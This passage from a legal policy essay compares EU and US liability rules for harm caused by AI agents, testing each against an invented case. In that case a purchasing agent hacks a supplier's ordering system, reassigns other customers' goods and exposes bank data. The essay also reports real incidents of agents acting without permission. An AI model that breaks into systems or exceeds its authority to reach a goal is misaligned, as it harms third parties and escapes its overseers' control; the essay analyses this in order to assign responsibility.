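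The Product Liability Directive is a better reply to these criticisms than Kokalari's argument that the AI Act is enough, which does not answer them. The Directive deals with part of the many-hands problem without requiring a regulator to understand every agent in advance. The software firm that sold Nora her agent has to pay for defects in the components it chose, so it has a reason to demand test results from the model provider and the toolmakers, and to stop using a tool whose maker refuses. The Directive also covers dangers that an update introduces after the sale. *Regulating AI Agents* recommends looking to tort and contract law, so this reply is compatible with much of its argument.

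The reply is weaker when users connect their own tools. A manufacturer is not responsible for another company's tool merely because it made the connection possible. If Nora had connected the agent to a faulty storage service she had chosen, she might have had to sue that service's maker. The software firm would still be liable if the agent itself was defective, for example because it was not built to handle foreseeable errors in such services.

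## American laws and bills that choose different defendants

The United States has no federal counterpart to Europe's Product Liability Directive. State law governs most lawsuits over accidents, and members of Congress disagree about which firm in an AI agent's chain should answer for harm. California's AB 316, which is in force, takes one possible defence away from every firm in the chain. The AI LEAD Act and the CLAIM Act would mainly make developers pay, while the RISE Act would protect some developers. The AI Agent Accountability Act would cover operators as well as developers, but only for hacking. Any of these four federal bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

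### A break-in at a supplier

An invented incident helps compare the measures. A retailer in Sacramento builds a purchasing agent on a model rented from a large provider. Before a heatwave, the retailer tells the agent to secure 500 fans, but the supplier has sold out. The agent breaks into the supplier's ordering system through a flaw it finds and reassigns other customers' fans to the retailer. The system goes down for two days, which costs the supplier $900,000. The agent also exposes the bank details of 200 people, who lose $500 each, bringing the total loss to $1 million.

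The provider knew from its own tests that the model could exploit such flaws. It had trained the model not to, but did not monitor customers' agents for signs of hacking. The retailer let its agent use the whole web. A week earlier the agent had tried to guess a password on another company's website, but nobody at the retailer read the log.

Suppose the chance of such a break-in was one in a hundred a year, which makes the expected annual harm $10,000. Monitoring this customer's agent would have cost the provider $3,000 a year and halved the risk, reducing the expected harm by $5,000. The provider should therefore have monitored it.

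### California removes one defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. The supplier could sue both the provider and the retailer, and neither could use that defense.

The supplier would still have to prove everything that a negligence claim normally requires. It might also face the limits that many American courts place on negligence claims for purely financial losses. AB 316 changes neither the requirements nor the limits. One of its supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, acknowledged that it does not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove.

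The law may not change the result of many cases. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant using the autonomy defence successfully. It cited Air Canada's defence in the Moffatt case as an example of a failed attempt.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to an earlier version of the bill. They feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or another party's fault. The final text expressly allows evidence on all three.

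Defendants cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but they can still make a better argument, that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recognised that rules that depend on foreseeability may be hard to apply to unpredictable systems. In the fan case the argument is weak, because the provider had seen the model exploit similar flaws and the retailer had a warning in its log. The argument would be stronger if nobody had seen that kind of failure before.

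AB 316 does keep firms from having a legal reason to supervise their agents less. If courts had accepted the autonomy defence, a retailer that approved none of its agent's actions could have blamed the software, while one that approved every action would have been responsible for them.

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws, which might include AB 316.

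### The AI LEAD Act puts developers first

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue a developer in federal court on four grounds: negligence in the product's design, negligence in its warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, and a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable for such a defect, even if it had "exercised all possible care" and had no contract with the victim.

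The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, so a provider could not treat its model's hacking ability as separate from the product it had designed. Victims bringing a design claim would not always have to prove exactly what went wrong, because a court could infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

But victims who sue over a design normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. The bill attaches this requirement to negligence claims but describes it in the language of strict liability, so courts might apply it to strict liability claims too. If they did, a strict liability claim over a model's design would be much like a negligence claim. In the fan case, the victims could offer a version of the product with monitoring as the alternative.

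Bexis (2025), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, points out that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. This omission matters less for software than for medicines, because a factory can produce one contaminated bottle in an otherwise good batch, while every customer who uses the same version of a model gets the same weights.

A deployer that uses a licensed product as its developer intended would normally owe nothing. It would be liable as a developer if it intentionally misused the product, or if it changed the product's purpose or function in a way the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated.

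The retailer in the example would probably count as a developer, alongside the model provider, because it built the agent and the bill's definition includes anyone who designs or codes an AI system for their own use. If it had bought a finished agent and used it as intended, a court would dismiss it from the case as long as the agent's developer was also a defendant and could pay. The bill would give small firms a reason to buy agents instead of building them, which is sensible if the seller knows more about safety than they do.

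A deployer could also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or out of the court's reach. The deployer could then try to recover what it paid from the developer, but a claim against an insolvent company is worth little. Deployers would therefore have reason to check a developer's finances before choosing its product, and to be wary of an open-weight model from a developer that nobody could sue. Foreign developers would have to appoint a representative in the United States to receive legal papers.

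If the developer and the deployer both contributed to the harm, the bill would make them "jointly and severally liable" for the portion that each caused. The wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally covers the whole loss.

A developer could not use its contract with a deployer to waive the deployer's rights or to limit liability unreasonably. Courts would have to decide whether a cap equal to a year's fees is unreasonable, and whether the rule covers a clause that makes the deployer reimburse the developer. A developer could argue that such a clause does not limit liability, because it shifts the cost to the deployer without reducing what the victim can recover.

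The section of the bill that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general, although the bill's definition of a claimant includes companies and its findings mention harm to small businesses. If only those listed can sue, the 200 people could sue over their $100,000, but the supplier would need some other law to recover its $900,000.

The expected loss to individuals is $1,000 a year, so monitoring would reduce the provider's liability to them by $500, a sixth of what monitoring costs. The supplier would keep its claims under state law, which the bill would override only where the two conflict. Those claims would have to supply most of the provider's incentive to take precautions.

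The bill would also go further than the European directive by covering financial and reputational injury. Jake Moffatt could have used it to claim for his lost bereavement discount if Air Canada's chatbot had been defective.

The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, according to the sponsors' summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. This would compensate more victims, but it could not change how careful anyone had been.

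In the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement, Hawley compared AI to a toy car whose maker has to pay if it breaks and injures a child. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The bill might delay some products, but a rule that covers only defects would still let a developer sell a risky product that is as safe as it reasonably can be. The bill was still in the committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker page *AI LEAD Act*.

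### The RISE Act relies on professionals

US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The bill would protect a developer from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish and keep up to date a model card, which describes the product's training data, performance and limitations, and a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour.

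*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) says that the bill doesn't grant blanket immunity. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers would still have a duty to check an AI system's output, and would have better information for choosing a system.

The proposal makes most sense for advice. If a model suggests the wrong dose of a medicine, a doctor can check it against the patient's records, which the developer has never seen. So the doctor is probably the cheapest cost avoider, and usually has insurance to pay the patient.

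It makes less sense for an agent that acts without waiting for the professional. The Act would not apply to the retailer's agent, because no licensed professional was serving a client. If an engineer had instead used the same agent to order fans for a client's building, the engineer could have checked the order but probably could not have known that the agent was about to hack the supplier.

The provider's immunity would then depend on whether the break-in was an "error". CongressDocket, a site that summarises bills, describes an error as a false, misleading or incomplete output, or a failure to perform a function that the developer had promised. A break-in does not produce a false answer, but a provider that had promised its agent would respect access controls could call the break-in a failure to perform. The more broadly courts read "failure to perform", the less reason the provider would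 have to pay for monitoring, because it would owe nothing as long as its documents were in order.

The immunity would not cover ordinary consumer use. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025), which compares liability with conditional immunity, cites a report that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent someone's money without permission. The Act would not have protected OpenAI in that case because no professional was serving a client.

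In April 2026, the American Institute of Physics' tracking page for the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025 listed no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act is limited to hacking

The attacks on outsiders during AI companies' tests in the summer of 2026 led to two further proposals and drew attention to a gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law that Amazon had used against Perplexity. Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a person who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would certainly commit a crime, but that the question is harder when an agent does it. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raises the same question about the company behind the agent.

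Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want to amend the hacking law to cover both operators and developers. Under their proposal, as described in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face the same liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

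In the fan case, the provider clearly knew that its model could hack. The parties would dispute whether a reasonable developer would have monitored its customers' agents. On the figures given, $3,000 of monitoring would have prevented $5,000 of expected harm, so a court that used the Hand formula should find that a reasonable developer would have done so. The supplier could probably sue, because the hacking law already allows some private claims over losses of at least $5,000.

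The retailer would be in a better position, because recklessness usually means ignoring a serious known risk, and nobody at the retailer had read the log that showed the attempt to guess a password. An operator that read its logs and did nothing would therefore be easier to convict than one that never opened them. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it would be safer to judge operators by what they should have known, which is the standard the bill applies to developers.

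Criminal penalties could also deter judgment-proof operators, who have little reason to fear damages but care about going to prison. According to 葉, Murphy said that executives could also face jail. That threat may change how a large company behaves even if it could easily pay the damages. It would do little to deter an operator whom nobody can find, such as the person behind MJ Rathbun.

The threat of prison might also make developers too cautious. Security companies use models to find flaws so they can fix them, and a developer may be unable to tell their requests from an attacker's. If a court could later call its safeguards unreasonable, a developer might refuse both, which would leave the security companies' customers less secure.

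Hawley and Murphy announced the bill on 1 October 2026, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Reports differ on whether the senators had introduced it. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they had, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) describes plans to introduce it.

### The CLAIM Act would make careful developers pay

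Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The draft would make developers responsible for harm their agents cause, even if the developers had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. Trahan's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, described the bill as a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

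If the model provider counted as the agent's developer, it would have to pay for the break-in whether or not it had monitored the agent. It would start monitoring, because monitoring costs $3,000 and would reduce its expected damages by $5,000 a year. It would probably raise its fees to cover the remaining $5,000 of expected damages.

Making only the provider pay does less to encourage precautions by the retailer, which then has no direct reason to read its logs or limit which websites its agent visits. The provider could offer a discount to customers who did these things, but only if it could check. The retailer might also be a developer because it built the agent, and the two firms would then argue about how much each should pay.

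The table compares what would happen in the fan case. It assumes that courts read each proposal in the ways described above.

| Measure | Who pays | What the provider does beforehand | What the retailer does beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Whichever firms the victims can prove were careless | Monitors, if it expects victims to win often enough | Reads its logs and restricts web access |
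| AI LEAD Act | Provider and retailer, for the 200 people's losses; state law decides the supplier's claim | Looks for defects and warns customers, but has little extra reason to monitor | Considers buying a finished agent from a developer that can pay |
| RISE Act | Same as without the Act, since no professional is involved | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Provider, if it should have monitored; retailer, only if reckless | Monitors and limits hacking | Acts on warnings it knows about, but may avoid looking for them |
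| CLAIM Act draft | Provider, even if careful | Monitors and raises its fees | Little, unless the fee depends on its precautions |

### Is existing law good enough?

The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch argued in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that AI agents mostly resemble other products and that tort law needs some specific adjustments, not a new system. Courts already deal with uncertain causes, for example in medical malpractice cases where a patient might not have recovered even with good treatment. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also consider existing law largely adequate. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made part of the same case to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes him praising the common law as "flexible and adaptable enough" to handle new situations.

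The fan case partly supports this view. Both firms skipped a cheap precaution, and a court could call that careless under existing legal theory. A negligence rule would also let a careful provider sell its model without paying for every misuse.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, has written a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI systems. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. It adds that these companies use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms, which have little ability to test or repair the AI models.

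The facts victims must prove could determine whether the provider monitors the agent. Suppose a provider that loses a case must pay the whole loss. Under negligence, it can spend $3,000 on monitoring and owe nothing, or skip monitoring and risk being found careless. If victims could prove carelessness only a quarter of the time, skipping would cost it $2,500 a year on average, so it would skip. Under strict liability, victims would need to prove only that the agent caused the loss. If they could do this nine times in ten, skipping would cost the provider $9,000 a year on average and monitoring would cost $7,500, including damages for the losses that monitoring didn't prevent, so the provider would monitor.

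Negligence can be the stronger incentive, however. In this example, it makes the provider monitor if victims win more than 30 per cent of the time, while strict liability does so only if they win more than 60 per cent, because a careful provider escapes all liability under negligence but still pays for half the accidents under strict liability. The case for strict liability here therefore depends on how much easier it makes it for victims to win. If courts could force providers to disclose their test results and logs, as they can under the European directive, negligence might make providers take enough care, but it still wouldn't limit the number of risky agents in use.

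### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, favours strict liability partly because a court in a negligence case rarely asks whether the developer should have released the system at all, even if nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe. Strict liability would make the developer consider that question.

Weil also warned, as Stanciuc reports, that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. That could have happened in the fan case if the provider had monitored properly and the retailer had read its logs, but the agent had still broken in. The supplier would have lost $900,000 although nobody had been careless or intended any harm.

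A defender of existing law could reply that this gap is narrower than it sounds, because a civil claim does not require a crime and many incidents involve a missed precaution. The supplier can also protect itself by repairing flaws in its system and buying cyber insurance, and it might do less of both if it knew that the provider would pay for every break-in. Weil's argument is stronger where victims can do little to protect themselves, and where only the developer could have restrained the system.

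Some supporters of strict liability would therefore limit it. LaCasse reports that Ohm recommended it for serious physical injuries and deaths from AI-related cyberattacks, and proposed applying it to deployers as well as developers. The Future of Life Institute would reserve it for catastrophes. Under either limit, the supplier would have to prove negligence, but developers would not have to insure every business against a few days of lost sales.

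No version of strict liability works well against a judgment-proof developer. Congress would have to require insurance or let a regulator stop such a developer from releasing a dangerous system.

### The administration prefers lawsuits to new rules

The Trump administration also says developers should pay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would ensure safety better than new rules. A regulator has to guess which precautions will be worthwhile when the technology changes every month, whereas a company that expects to pay for accidents can work this out for itself. President Trump and many Republicans also fear that regulation would help China catch up, according to Roll Call.

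This argument assumes that the law already reaches the creators, which is doubtful. The hacking law requires intent, and proving negligence may require evidence held inside the company. A usage policy or an indemnity can make a customer pay instead. Congress would have to change the law roughly as Trahan or Hawley proposes to make Bessent's principle true. Hawley says the maker of a product that shuts down a hospital or a bank should be responsible, which is close to Bessent's position.

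Liability is also slow, since a lawsuit over the July attacks could take years while developers release new models every few months. Some of the senators who want more liability also want other rules. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, for example, have proposed that the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. Such tests could also produce the evidence that a victim would later need in court.

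### Several agents and no single developer

Srinivasan, another writer on AI liability, points out that the proposed rules assume a single developer made the agent that causes harm. But agents from several providers may combine, and nobody may have chosen the combination, a problem that better evidence would not solve.

Suppose a delivery company's agent gives out order numbers to help people trace late parcels, and the supplier's customer-service agent accepts an order number as proof of identity. The retailer's purchasing agent, still looking for fans, gets another customer's order number from the delivery company's agent and gives it to the supplier's agent, which then lets the purchasing agent redirect that customer's fans. A different provider trained each agent's model, and each agent had passed its tests. No agent exploited a flaw in the supplier's software.

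Testing every combination of agents in advance would be impractical. With 100 agents, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and every update creates new ones. The companies that deployed the agents didn't choose the combination. The retailer chose its own agent and probably didn't know that the delivery company had one.

AB 316 would stop all of these companies from blaming the software, but each could say that it had not foreseen what the others' agents would do. Under the AI LEAD Act, the victim would have to find a defect or carelessness in a particular product. The AI Agent Accountability Act might not apply, because it is unclear whether anybody hacked anything. The CLAIM Act's approach would not require anyone to find carelessness, but someone would still have to decide which developers had caused the loss and how to divide it.

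Dividing liability for a loss can weaken the incentive to prevent it. Suppose three providers equally share an expected loss of $9,000 a year, and one of them could prevent it for $4,000. The repair is worthwhile for society, but it would save that provider only $3,000, so the provider doesn't make it. A negligence rule could do better, because a court might make the one careless provider pay the full $9,000. But the court could do this only if the provider should have foreseen the combination.

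In OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, agents cooperated in ways their developer had not planned. But one company had trained and run all of them, so there was a single party to hold responsible once it came forward. If the agents had come from ten companies, Hugging Face might have needed records from all ten just to find out what had happened.

A more practical approach is to look at where agents interact. The supplier can decide which outside agents its own agent will deal with and what it accepts as proof of identity. It can know that an order number is poor proof without predicting every combination. This makes the supplier the cheapest cost avoider for the redirected fans, although it would have been the victim in the original break-in. A rule that always named the developer would have the customer who lost the fans sue the wrong company.
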